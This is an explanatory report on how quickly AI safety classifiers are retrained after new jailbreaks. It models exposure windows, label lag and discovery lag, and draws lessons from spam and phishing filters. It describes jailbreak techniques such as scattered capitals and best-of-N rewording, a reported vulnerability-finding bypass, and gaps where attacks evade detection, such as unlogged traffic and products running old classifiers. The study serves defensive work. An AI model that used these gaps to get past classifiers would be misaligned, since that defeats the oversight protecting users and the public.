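# Label Lag and Retraining Frequency in AI Safety Classifiers

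## What safety classifiers do and why they go out of date

A safety classifier is a separate machine-learning model that labels requests to an AI model, or the AI model's answers, as allowed or harmful. Companies that offer AI models to the public use safety classifiers to keep people from getting help with things like chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The AI models are also trained to refuse such requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging requests that get a model to give help its safeguards should block.

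A classifier learns from examples that existed before it was trained. If someone then invents a jailbreak unlike anything in the training data, the classifier may miss it until the company notices the attack, labels some examples, trains a new version and releases it. The exposure window is the time from an attack's first use until a released defence blocks it. Its length depends largely on label lag, which is the time from noticing an attack to having examples with trusted labels, and on retraining cadence, which is how often the company trains and releases a new version. Filters for spam, phishing and malware have had the same weakness for much longer.

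### Where a classifier sits

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also uses them to build its classifiers. Some classifiers get only written instructions for the task, and others get extra training for it.

A classifier's position determines what text it can use. An input classifier can block a request before the AI model writes anything harmful, but it scores the request alone. An output classifier scores the answer, so it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request, though it may miss one that uses harmless words in place of the names of dangerous chemicals. The system in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had one of each. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. This classifier first scores the request by itself, then scores the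 answer in batches while the AI model is writing, and can cut the answer off partway.

Other checks run afterward and do not block anything. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it used more powerful offline classifiers, alongside the real-time ones, to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation right after responding and assign it a priority score for human review. Because Claude is judging its own conversation, self-assessment is not a separate classifier in the sense above. Like the offline classifiers, it is meant to find misuse that the blocking classifiers let through.

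A conversation can continue after a block. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it sent requests flagged by its classifiers to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified users of the switch.

### From a score to a block

A classifier gives each request a score, and the system acts when the score reaches a threshold that someone has chosen. With scores from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.8, the system blocks a request that scores 0.85 and allows one that scores 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, it would block both, whether or not either is harmful.

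Two rates describe the mistakes. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items the classifier lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives a million requests and that one in a thousand is harmful:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

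The false negative rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The false positive rate is 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. Both sound respectable, yet the classifier has blocked 10,940 requests and only 950 of them, fewer than one in eleven, were harmful. In general, if *h* is the harmful share of traffic, the share of blocks that are correct is

*h* × (1 − false negative rate) ÷ [*h* × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − *h*) × false positive rate].

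When *h* is tiny, the share of blocks that are correct depends mostly on the false positive rate. In the example, cutting that rate to 0.1% would still leave slightly more than half of all blocks falling on harmless requests. The rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for nine blocks in ten to be correct. Catching all 50 of the missed harmful requests would hardly change the share.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a study of how jailbreak detectors age, lists an exceptionally low false positive rate among the requirements for a usable detector. Developers often fix this rate first and accept the resulting false negative rate. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. For 100,000 conversations, that means placing the threshold just below the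 hundredth-highest score.

They later ran a finished system on live traffic for a month and recorded its outputs without acting on them, a procedure known as shadow deployment. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. This is not a false positive rate, because it counts harmful and harmless queries together, but it means that at most 0.05% of queries were flagged wrongly.

Thresholds can be far looser when a false alarm doesn't inconvenience anyone. The same system had two stages. A classifier that used very little compute scored all traffic and sent about 5.5% of it to a second classifier that used more. The system refused a query only if a weighted average of the two scores was high enough. A false alarm at the first stage used some extra compute, but the user didn't notice it. Zhang and colleagues could likewise work at a false positive rate of 1% because their flags went into a queue for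 human review.

When flags do lead to blocks, the choice of threshold is partly commercial. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said that users were looking to rely less on Claude, in part because of such interventions. A more accurate classifier eases the trade-off. Anthropic chose a wider margin for the later Fable 5.1, which had greater cyber capabilities, and still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

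Adjusting the threshold is therefore a limited defense against a new jailbreak. An attack unlike anything in the training data may score no higher than ordinary traffic, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also block much of that traffic. To catch the attack without blocking so much else, the company has to train the classifier further.

### Three kinds of drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the data a classifier sees or in which items count as harmful. Ordinary machine learning assumes that training examples and future items come from the same fixed distribution. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) explains that unless this holds, a classifier's error rate on its training examples is not a good guide to its error rate on future items. Drift breaks this assumption, so a good test score from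 the spring is weak evidence of how well the classifier will perform in the autumn.

Drift can change *p(x)*, the mix of incoming requests *x*, or *p(y | x)*, the correct label *y* for a given request. For safety classifiers, it helps to separate three cases because each needs a different fix.

A classifier can go out of date when a familiar harm appears in an unfamiliar form. Anthropic's 2025 post mentions jailbreaks that only scatter capital letters through a sentence. A request for a mustard gas recipe is still harmful when written this way, and the rules already cover it. Only the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, has changed, because requests now take a form that was rare or absent in the training data. The fix is to add examples in the new form with the existing label.

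A classifier can go out of date when a new kind of harm appears in ordinary wording. Fable 5's classifiers cover distillation, which means extracting an AI model's abilities to train a competing model, typically by collecting its answers in bulk. A request made for this purpose can read like any other question about code or mathematics. Training a classifier on weapons and hacking does not teach it to give such a request a high score, and adding more examples of disguised weapons requests would not help. Gomes and colleagues use the term "concept evolution" for the arrival of items from a class that nobody has yet identified. A classifier whose only labels are "allowed" and "harmful" puts those items under "allowed". Someone has to recognise the harm and write a rule for it before anyone can label an example.

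**A policy change can alter the correct label.** Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, including everyday questions such as what a lab result means. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote the rules to allow harmless uses, consulted internal and external experts, prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. The new rules changed the correct label for the lab-result question, so any old training example that marked such a question for blocking was now mislabeled. After a change like this, the developer must first relabel or discard the outdated examples.

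New harms and new policies overlap, since writing a rule against distillation is itself a change of policy. A new harm starts with users doing something new, while a new policy starts with the company changing its mind about something old. A label can also change while the wording of a rule stays the same. For example, Anthropic aims to block the use of Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. Vulnerabilities that other models can find belong to a lower-risk category, much of which the company expects to allow. A request can therefore move from the first category to the second as soon as a competitor releases a better model.

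Research on drift does not always cover all three cases. Piet and colleagues let the mix of prompts and the proportion of malicious ones vary over time, but assume that the correct label of a prompt never changes. This simplification is sensible for studying jailbreaks, but it means they cannot test how a classifier performs under a revised policy.

### Why a separate classifier can change faster

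Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a frontier model in response to each new jailbreak is expensive and slow, and that the safety training of deployed models often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more. A classifier is a smaller model with one task, so retraining it takes less computing. Developers then only need to test whether it blocks the right things, whereas retraining the AI model could disrupt anything people use it for.

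Researchers at Amazon reported a bypass, a way of prompting Anthropic's Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded to their report with export controls on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, and by 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier to target that behaviour. The biology update took "several weeks" and involved rewriting the rules as well as retraining. A separate classifier therefore does not guarantee a quick fix. In the biology case, the list of tasks suggests that much of the time went on deciding what the classifier should do.

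Some designs give up part of this advantage. The first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' system is a linear probe, a small classifier that works on the AI model's internal activations as the model generates text. The probe takes almost no compute to run, but it depends on the internals of one particular model, so a new model needs a new probe.

### The update loop

The exposure window begins when somebody first uses an attack successfully. Usually nobody at the company knows the date, and investigators have to reconstruct it later from stored traffic, if that traffic still exists. Anthropic keeps traffic from Fable 5 and models of similar capability for 30 days, partly to detect novel attacks, and then deletes it in almost all cases. If an attack began two months before anyone noticed it, the traffic from its first use may already have been deleted.

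Discovery lag is the time between an attack's first use and the defender noticing it. Defenders can discover attacks through offline classifiers, self-assessment, outside researchers and user reports. Anthropic was fortunate to learn of the June bypass from outside researchers.

The next delay, label lag, is the time between noticing an odd conversation and having training data. In that time, someone must confirm that the attack works, decide whether the output counts as harmful under the current rules, and gather or write enough examples to learn from. Drift research uses a related term, verification latency, which Gomes and colleagues define as the time between an item's arrival and its label's arrival. This period starts earlier than label lag, so for the first request in a new attack it includes both discovery lag and label lag. Verification latency is infinite for items that never receive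 a label, which will be nearly all items on a service with millions of conversations.

Labelled examples don't improve a classifier until it is trained on them. If the company retrains on a fixed schedule and attacks turn up at random times, the examples wait, on average, half the interval between training runs. The training itself takes further time.

Testing adds further delay. The new version has to block the new attack, keep blocking the old ones and leave harmless traffic alone, and the last of these is easy to get wrong in a hurry. Anthropic's June classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which the company accepted but promised to reduce. Shadow deployment can reveal such errors before they affect users, but the old classifier stays in use until the trial ends.

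Release is the last step. The delays from discovery to release add up to the exposure window, which closes once the new version is screening the traffic that the attack uses. Until the retrained classifier is ready, a company can use a stopgap, which is a temporary measure to reduce harm. An unintended stopgap occurred in June, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone because it could not check users' nationality as the export controls required. For nearly three weeks, there was no public model on which anyone could use the bypass.

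Attackers meanwhile adapt to whatever the company releases. Cunningham and colleagues assume that adversaries develop new attacks to get around defences that used to work. Each attack that succeeds starts another period in which the classifier is out of date.

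## How to measure the exposure window

The idea of an exposure window comes from software security. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, credit Bruce Schneier with first defining it. They consider a software flaw a threat until the fix has reached every affected machine. A developer can estimate the average window for a safety classifier from four quantities.

### The average window under a fixed schedule

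Let *D* be the discovery lag, *L* the label lag and *V* the time it takes to train, test and release a new version. Suppose a training round starts every *C* days and uses whatever labelled examples exist at that moment. The examples for a new attack are ready *D* + *L* days after its first use. They go into the next round, and the new version is released *V* days after that round starts.

The wait depends on where in the cycle the examples arrive. Examples finished just before a round wait almost no time, and examples finished just after one wait almost *C* days. If every moment in the cycle is equally likely, the average wait is *C*/2, so

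mean window = *D* + *L* + *C*/2 + *V*.

*D*, *L* and *V* can be averages over many attacks, because the average times for the stages add up to the average for the whole window, even when the stages influence each other. Adding the median times can give the wrong median for the whole window.

The *C*/2 term assumes that attacks arrive independently of the retraining schedule. An attacker who knew the schedule, and could guess how long discovery and labelling take, could time an attack so that its examples just missed a round, making the wait close to *C*. Staff who hurry to finish labels before a round would shorten the wait.

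The average wait also depends on how quickly the number of attacks is growing. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, warn that assuming events are evenly spread over an interval becomes inaccurate when the interval is long, because their true timing depends on how the epidemic is developing. If new attacks doubled every 30 days, more of them would fall late in each monthly cycle, and the average wait would be about 13 days instead of 15.

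Irregular retraining rounds have a larger effect. Suppose the gaps alternate between 10 and 50 days. The average gap is still 30 days, but five attacks in six fall in a long gap, where the average wait for the next round is 25 days. The average wait overall is nearly 22 days. A company that retrains "about monthly" should therefore use its actual dates.

Take an example with *D* = 5, *L* = 10 and *V* = 3 days:

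| Retraining | Average wait (*C*/2) | Mean window | Shortest and longest window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly (*C* = 30) | 15 days | 33 days | 18 to 48 days |
| Weekly (*C* = 7) | 3.5 days | 21.5 days | 18 to 25 days |
| Daily (*C* = 1) | 0.5 days | 18.5 days | 18 to 19 days |

Moving from monthly to weekly retraining shortens the exposure window by 11.5 days, but moving from weekly to daily shortens it by only 3 more. Daily retraining also requires seven times as many rounds as weekly retraining, with about three versions in training or testing at any time. Even continuous retraining could not bring the window below 18 days.

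Once retraining is weekly, faster discovery and labelling can shorten the window more than further increases in retraining frequency. Halving the label lag would save 5 days, and noticing attacks after one day instead of five would save 4. Each day cut from *D* or *L* shortens the window by a full day, while each day cut from *C* shortens it by half a day.

Three days is a plausible value for *V* when a company has a fast process. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), creating a new classifier from reported jailbreaks took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but deploying it could take days. Computing time was the smallest part of *V*. Anthropic estimated that it could often adjust its classifiers in 1 to 10 days, but that attacks exposing a fundamental weakness might require new defences that take weeks to months to develop.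 The retraining cadence hardly affects the exposure window for such attacks.

### From days to harm

The length of a window leaves out how many people used the attack and what they got from it. A rough measure of harm adds these up over the days *t* of the window:

harm = Σ (attempts on day *t*) × (miss rate on day *t*) × (severity of each success).

The miss rate is the false negative rate for this one attack. It can be close to 100% while the classifier's overall false negative rate is 5%, since a new attack makes up only a small part of all harmful traffic.

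Severity is harder to quantify. Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack skills, with levels from 0 to 4. The level depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many tasks it works on, which both belong in the severity term. It also depends on how easily an attacker can obtain the technique and turn it into a working attack. Those two factors affect how quickly use spreads, so a developer who used the overall level as the severity term would partly count the spread twice. Each level is also meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so level 4 is much more than twice as bad as level 2.

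A jailbreak's severity can change while the exposure window is open. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. It would give an attacker nothing new today, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

To see how much the number of attempts matters, compare two attacks with the same severity and a miss rate of 90%. One user keeps the first attack private and makes 20 attempts a day. The other also starts at 20 attempts a day, but its inventor publishes it and the number doubles every three days. The numbers are invented:

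| | Successes in a 21-day window | Successes in a 14-day window | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by one user | 378 | 252 | 33% |
| Published | about 8,800 | about 1,700 | 81% |

With the same 21-day window, the published attack succeeds about 23 times as often as the private one. Four-fifths of the published attack's successes come in the last week, so even a modest cut in the window prevents most of the harm. For the private attack, the harm falls only in proportion to the cut.

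Real growth eventually slows. Piet and colleagues modelled how people choose among the jailbreaks on a public sharing site. In their model, novice users pick a jailbreak with probability proportional to its net votes, while experienced users favour whichever one is gaining votes fastest. Experienced users can therefore move on to a newer jailbreak while novices keep using an older one with more net votes. Once a company can recognise an attack in its logs, it can count the attempts directly instead of modelling them.

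Software attacks show the same contrast between private and public use. Bilge and Dumitras studied zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before its public disclosure. Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws they identified were used against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in their data. Disclosure lets defenders start work, but it also attracts many more attackers. After disclosure, the number of malware variants exploiting the flaws rose by between 183 and 85,000 a day.

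Private attacks are likely to have longer windows than public ones, so the equal windows in the example favour the defender. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts shared online, found that prompts reached websites an average of 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Its users had asked each other to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection.

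The simple sum also counts 50 answers to one person the same as one answer each to 50 people, which is wrong for some of the worst harms. Anthropic's 2025 report assumes that a non-expert building a chemical or biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A private jailbreak that works for four months could therefore be worse than a public one that works for three days, which might give thousands of people one worrying answer each without giving anyone enough help to complete such a project.

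Anthropic also considered the share of days on which help is available. It expected highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks that work across a whole domain to be available on at most 10–20% of days. If each jailbreak stayed usable for five days after publication, one new jailbreak every 50 days would reach 10%. This measure excludes any private use before publication, which Anthropic considered a less likely route to a weapon.

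A stopgap can reduce harm without changing the length of the window. The window for the June bypass of Fable 5 lasted at most 22 days, from the model's release on 9 June until Anthropic restored access with the new classifier on 1 July. Access was suspended on 12 June, so public attempts could succeed only during the first few days.

### Searching the logs for first use

To measure *D*, a company has to estimate when an attack was first used. Once someone has identified the attack, the company can make this estimate by searching its stored records for earlier uses (a look-back search).

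Bilge and Dumitras searched download records for past zero-day attacks. They started with publicly disclosed flaws and found the names that the security company Symantec used for malware exploiting them. They used Symantec's antivirus reports to link these names to fingerprints of individual files, then looked for those fingerprints in a record of about 300 million files that users had downloaded since February 2008. If anyone had downloaded a malicious file before the flaw it exploited was disclosed, they counted that as a zero-day attack.

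The attacks had gone on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. Eleven of the 18 flaws had not previously been linked to zero-day attacks. The method missed an average of eight known zero-day flaws a year, partly because some malware changes its files from one victim to the next and some attacks do not use executable files.

Jailbreaks pose a similar difficulty because users reword them. Searching for an exact phrase finds copies of a prompt but not its variants. The company can find variants by running the retrained classifier over old traffic, but the classifier will also flag some harmless requests. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 false hits a day, so the earliest hit in a month of logs will almost certainly be false. Somebody has to review the early hits and date the attack from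 the first confirmed use.

Public archives can help date an attack that leaves traces outside the company. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) started with web pages that, in October 2025, contained text meant to hijack AI models that read them. It then looked for copies of those pages in the Internet Archive from about 3, 6 and 12 months earlier. If the text is in the 3-month copy but not in the 6-month copy, it probably appeared between those dates. The method misses pages whose owners removed the text before October, so it overrepresents attacks that last.

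A company can search its own traffic only as far back as its logs go. If it keeps 30 days of traffic, an attack that began 100 days ago will seem to have begun 30 days ago. The company should record the attack's age as "at least 30 days", particularly if there are confirmed uses on the oldest day in the logs. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes the same problem with computer break-ins. Some intruders had stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, but organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, so they could not see how the intruders had got in.

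According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a reason for the company's 30-day retention period is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker submits hundreds of slight rewordings of the same prompt and needs only one to get through. Anthropic keeps conversations from consumer accounts for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as breaking the rules. This longer record excludes conversations that no system flagged, so it is least useful for finding attacks that the classifiers missed.

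For some business customers, there are no logs to search. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company will not keep eligible customers' prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. OpenAI's existing safety systems for these customers check each interaction separately. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* offers eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until a new system is ready. Under the new system, customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's automated monitoring analyses a rolling window of traffic. If an attack starts among customers without stored data, a search of everyone else's traffic will give too late a start date.

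Log deletion also continues while staff work on the attack. If a company keeps logs for 30 days and waits for the retrained classifier before searching them, then during a 10-day label lag alone, it loses a third of the logged traffic it had when it noticed the attack. It can avoid this by saving the logs immediately. Anthropic's terms allow it to keep data past the normal deletion date for a safety investigation.

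### Attacks nobody has found yet

A look-back search can only date attacks that someone has found. Attacks that are still hidden tend to have the longest discovery lags, so an average over discovered attacks underestimates the exposure window.

Survival analysis, a branch of statistics developed to study how long patients live, can correct this. When a study ends, some patients are still alive, and the researchers know only that each has survived at least a certain number of days. Observations like these are called "right-censored". Leaving these patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is, because the study would count only those who had died.

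If red teamers have used an attack for 60 days without anyone noticing, its discovery lag is right-censored at 60 days, and the full window is right-censored for any attack that has been noticed but not yet blocked. But a jailbreak known only to its user does not appear in the data at all. Charniga and colleagues call this right truncation, and the standard method for censored data does not correct it.

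A company therefore needs attack start dates that do not depend on its own detection to treat undiscovered attacks as censored. It could ask red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) to use new jailbreaks on the live service without telling the staff who look for misuse.

Suppose red teamers start ten such attacks on different dates. When the company analyses the results, staff have discovered six of them, after 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and 35 days. The other four remain undiscovered after 10, 40, 60 and 60 days. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of attacks still undiscovered after *t* days as

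*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d* ÷ *n*) over every discovery day up to *t*,

where *d* is the number of attacks discovered on that day and *n* is the number that were still undiscovered and under observation just before it.

| Day | Undiscovered and under observation (*n*) | Discovered (*d*) | Estimated share still undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
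| 14 | 6 | 1 | 58% |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 35 | 4 | 1 | 35% |

The attack observed for only 10 days drops out of *n* after day 10, which is why *n* falls from 8 to 6. The estimated median discovery lag is 20 days, when the share of attacks still undiscovered first falls below half. For the six discovered attacks alone, the median would be 11.5 days.

The mean lag is the area under *S*(*t*). Up to day 60, this is about 31 days, compared with 14 days for the discovered attacks alone. Using 14 days for *D* would understate the exposure window by more than the 11.5 days that moving from monthly to weekly retraining saves.

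Even 31 days is too low, because the calculation stops at day 60, when 35% of attacks are still undiscovered. Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026), in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, applied the method to detectors that monitor a data stream for changes. They proved that cutting off observation biases both the Kaplan–Meier mean and the average over detected cases downward, but that this bias is never larger for the Kaplan–Meier mean.

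The method assumes that how long an attack is observed does not depend on how hard it is to discover. If red teamers stopped observing the attacks that seemed best hidden early, the estimate would again be too low. The planted attacks also need to resemble real ones, because a red team that uses only familiar tricks will measure only how quickly staff notice those tricks.

Tests of automated detectors can go wrong in the same way. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tested a detector that raises an alarm when a stream begins to include jailbreaks from an unfamiliar source. Anyone comparing its three settings by mean delay alone would choose the one that missed the most unfamiliar sources. That setting had the shortest mean delay, 8.9 steps, but detected only 47% of the sources, while another took 9.5 steps on average and detected 57%.

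Growth in the number of new attacks can also distort trends in lag over time, because many of the attacks discovered in a given month are recent and can only have had short lags. Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping cases by when they started rather than when they ended, then correcting for cases that have not ended yet.

Measured lag can rise because detection has improved. The security company Mandiant reported that the median time intruders spent in a network before detection rose from 11 to 14 days in 2025 because it had investigated more break-ins that had stayed hidden for a long time. Similarly, a company that starts discovering old jailbreaks should expect its average discovery lag to rise.

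### Reporting more than the mean

A few very long windows can pull the mean far above the typical case. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) found that software flaws took a mean of 34.2 days and a median of 9 to be fixed after disclosure, with about a quarter still unfixed after 30 days. Reporting only the mean would suggest that a month's exposure was normal, while reporting only the median would hide the slow quarter. The two are proportionally closer in Bilge and Dumitras's data, for which *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives a mean of 312 days and a median of 240.

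A company should therefore report the median and an upper percentile, such as the 90th, along with the mean. It can use the mean to estimate total exposure and the upper percentile to decide how long to keep logs. In the red-team example, the company can say only that the 90th percentile is more than 60 days, because the estimated share of undiscovered attacks never falls to 10%. With ten attacks, even the median is uncertain. Charniga and colleagues recommend giving the sample size and a confidence interval with every estimate.

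Separate figures for different kinds of attack are often more useful than one overall figure. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days for all the break-ins that Mandiant investigated, but 122 days for espionage. For jailbreaks, an obvious division is between public and private attacks.

The number of attacks belongs in the report too. The security company Qualys tracked how long organisations took to fix software flaws that the US government lists as exploited by attackers. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Qualys data shows vulnerability backlog widening sharply* that the median time to fix a flaw held steady over four years, but the number of cases rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. A classifier team's median window could likewise stay constant while its total exposure grew several times over.

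### When a fix closes only part of the window

The exposure window may not have a definite end, because a new classifier may block most uses of an attack and miss the rest. Anthropic's June classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, so the miss rate for that technique in the harm sum fell below 1% but not to zero.

A small miss rate matters more when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. The harm may still be low, because Anthropic said that what got through would not be detailed enough to help a cyberattacker. For a more dangerous attack, a 1% miss rate could leave the system exposed to anyone willing to automate the attempts.

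A fix may also be too narrow. A classifier trained on one wording of an attack can block that wording but miss a close variant, and an attacker who notices the block has a reason to look for one. The company should decide in advance how low the miss rate must be for the window to count as closed, and measure that rate on variants that were not in the training data. Otherwise it may record a variant as a new attack with a short discovery lag when the old attack never ended.

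Finally, a fix may not reach every product at once. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long fixes for the Linux kernel took to reach different versions of Android, which is built on that kernel. Among monthly versions that were vulnerable at the start, 39% of cases remained unpatched 30 days after the original fix and 8.5% after 90 days. In eight cases involving Pixel phones, the median delay was 181 days.

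AI companies control their own servers, so their delays should be much shorter, but they offer the same model through several apps and cloud services. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs could let harmful requests through however good the classifier was, and they recommend testing the whole system everywhere it runs.

Suppose the new classifier covers 80% of traffic and misses 1% of attempts, while the old one covers the other 20% and misses 90%. If attempts were distributed in proportion to traffic, the overall miss rate would be about 19%. But once attackers learn which product still runs the old classifier, they can all move to it, which brings the miss rate back to 90%.

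## What spam, phishing and malware filters showed about delay

Researchers measured delays like these in spam, phishing and malware filters long before AI companies needed safety classifiers. Some of the results apply directly to jailbreaks, but others depend on conditions that jailbreaks lack.

### Spam filters and daily labels

Simple rules could block early spam. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, recalls subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!" that an email program could easily detect. When filters began to scan message bodies for words such as "viagra", spammers put full stops inside the words or split them with invisible web-page code.

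With machine learning, spam filter developers could collect labelled mail instead of writing many of the rules themselves. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) describes this change at Microsoft, where research on learned filters began in 1997. For the first filter, 20 users labelled their own email by hand. Microsoft then left the filter unchanged for many months, and words like "free" and "money" remained good indicators of spam.

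As filters spread, spammers learned which words to avoid and which harmless words to add, so Microsoft needed more mail and fresher labels. By 2007 its webmail service, Hotmail, was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to mark a message from their own mail as spam or good. Training a new filter from scratch on more than a million messages took about an hour.

Training had become a tiny part of the exposure window. The volunteers also reduced discovery lag, because Hotmail could ask for a label without waiting for someone to complain about a message.

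Some of Hotmail's spam-filtering techniques worked well on a broad range of stored mail, but spammers found ways around them within a week of deployment. Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old.

Tracking only one known spam trick could give a false impression of progress. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail disguised letters as numeric codes. Filters learned to detect this easily, and by 2004 the share was 0%. Over the same period, the share of spam that split words with HTML comments, which is harder to detect, rose from 7% to 15%.

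It is less clear that spam was getting harder to filter. Goodman and his co-authors compared old and new filters on old and new mail, and found that the age of the mail made no material difference. They suggest that spammers may simply have been rotating between techniques. Fawcett found similar shifts in an archive of spam from 2002: words such as "free" and "click" came back throughout the year, words from a Nigerian money scam surged in a single week, and "christmas" surged near the end. A filter trained only on the latest few weeks of mail would lose what it had learned about last December, so frequent retraining still needs some old examples.

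### What late labels cost at TREC

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government-supported programme for comparing search and filtering methods, tested how late labels affect spam filters. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* describes two versions of the test. In both, a filter scored messages in chronological order. In the first, the filter learned the correct label immediately after scoring each message. In the second, the label arrived after a random delay that averaged 500 to 1,000 messages, depending on the collection, to imitate someone who reads email every few days.

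Nine groups entered filters, and the four collections held about 164,000 messages in total. The main measure was the probability that a filter would rate a random spam message as less suspicious than a random legitimate one. Lower is better:

| Filter | Immediate labels | Delayed labels | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSBF-Lua (Fidelis Assis) | 0.030% | 0.191% | 6.5 times |
| Tufts University | 0.037% | 0.108% | 2.9 times |
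| CRM114 (Mitsubishi) | 0.098% | 0.174% | 1.8 times |
| Humboldt University | 0.173% | 0.201% | 1.2 times |

The delay changed which filter was best. OSBF-Lua led with immediate labels, but the Tufts filter did much better than OSBF-Lua when labels came late. A developer who compared the two only with immediate labels would have chosen the worse one for a real mailbox.

The Humboldt filter lost very little performance when labels were delayed. Cormack (2007), in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, notes that its designers trained it extensively before the test, which may explain why it depended less on fresh labels. With delayed labels, it had the best result on the English collection, although the Tufts filter did better overall across the four collections.

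Even with delayed labels, these filters rarely ranked a pair of messages wrongly. But that error rate is an average over the whole stream, and most spam in a stream resembles earlier spam. Late labels should do the most damage on new campaigns, and the average doesn't show errors on those separately.

Every label in the 2006 test eventually arrived. Cormack considered withholding some permanently, but argued that this would be equivalent to training on a smaller collection. That is true if the missing labels are a random selection, but if they belong mainly to attacks that nobody noticed, the filter gets plenty of examples of old attacks and none of the new ones.

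The following year's test included versions in which some labels never arrived or some users never reported errors (Cormack, 2007, *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview*). According to Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*, the public collection held 75,419 messages that reached one server over three months, and the delayed version supplied labels for only the first 10,000. A filter had to classify the remaining 65,419 without further correction.

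In another version, a filter could request labels for a limited number of messages. Sculley and Wachman's filter, entered from Tufts, performed nearly as well with a small fraction of the labels as with all of them. Having few labels is therefore less of a handicap when the filter can select which messages people review.

### Phishing campaigns that outran the blacklists

A phishing page imitates a real company's website to steal passwords or financial details. Web browsers warn users about such pages, often by checking a blacklist of known ones. *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists* (Sheng et al., 2009) tested eight anti-phishing toolbars on 191 phishing pages that were less than 30 minutes old. Most of the blacklists caught fewer than 20% of the pages at the start. Twelve hours later, the blacklists included between 47% and 83% of the pages, but 63% of the phishing campaigns had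 lasted less than two hours.

A report of 83% coverage after 12 hours would therefore have greatly overstated how many people the blacklist protected. Two tools that combined a blacklist with heuristics, which look for general signs of phishing, caught significantly more pages at the start.

Human checking caused part of the delay. PhishTank, a public blacklist, relied on volunteers to verify each submitted page. It reported a median verification time of over ten hours in March 2009 and over fifty hours in June. Either delay would have been longer than most campaigns in the toolbar test.

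Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, later measured how many victims such delays led to. Phishing pages often load images or scripts from the website they imitate, and the real company's logs record each request. The researchers worked with a major financial services company and, in a year of its logs ending in September 2019, found 4.8 million visits to phishing pages by people the company could recognise. The method covered about 39% of the known phishing hostnames aimed at the company.

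They measured average times relative to the moment an anti-phishing organisation detected a page:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 h 42 min before detection | First visit by a non-victim, probably the attacker testing the page |
| 8 h 44 min before detection | First victim visits |
| Detection | The page appears in a feed of known phishing addresses |
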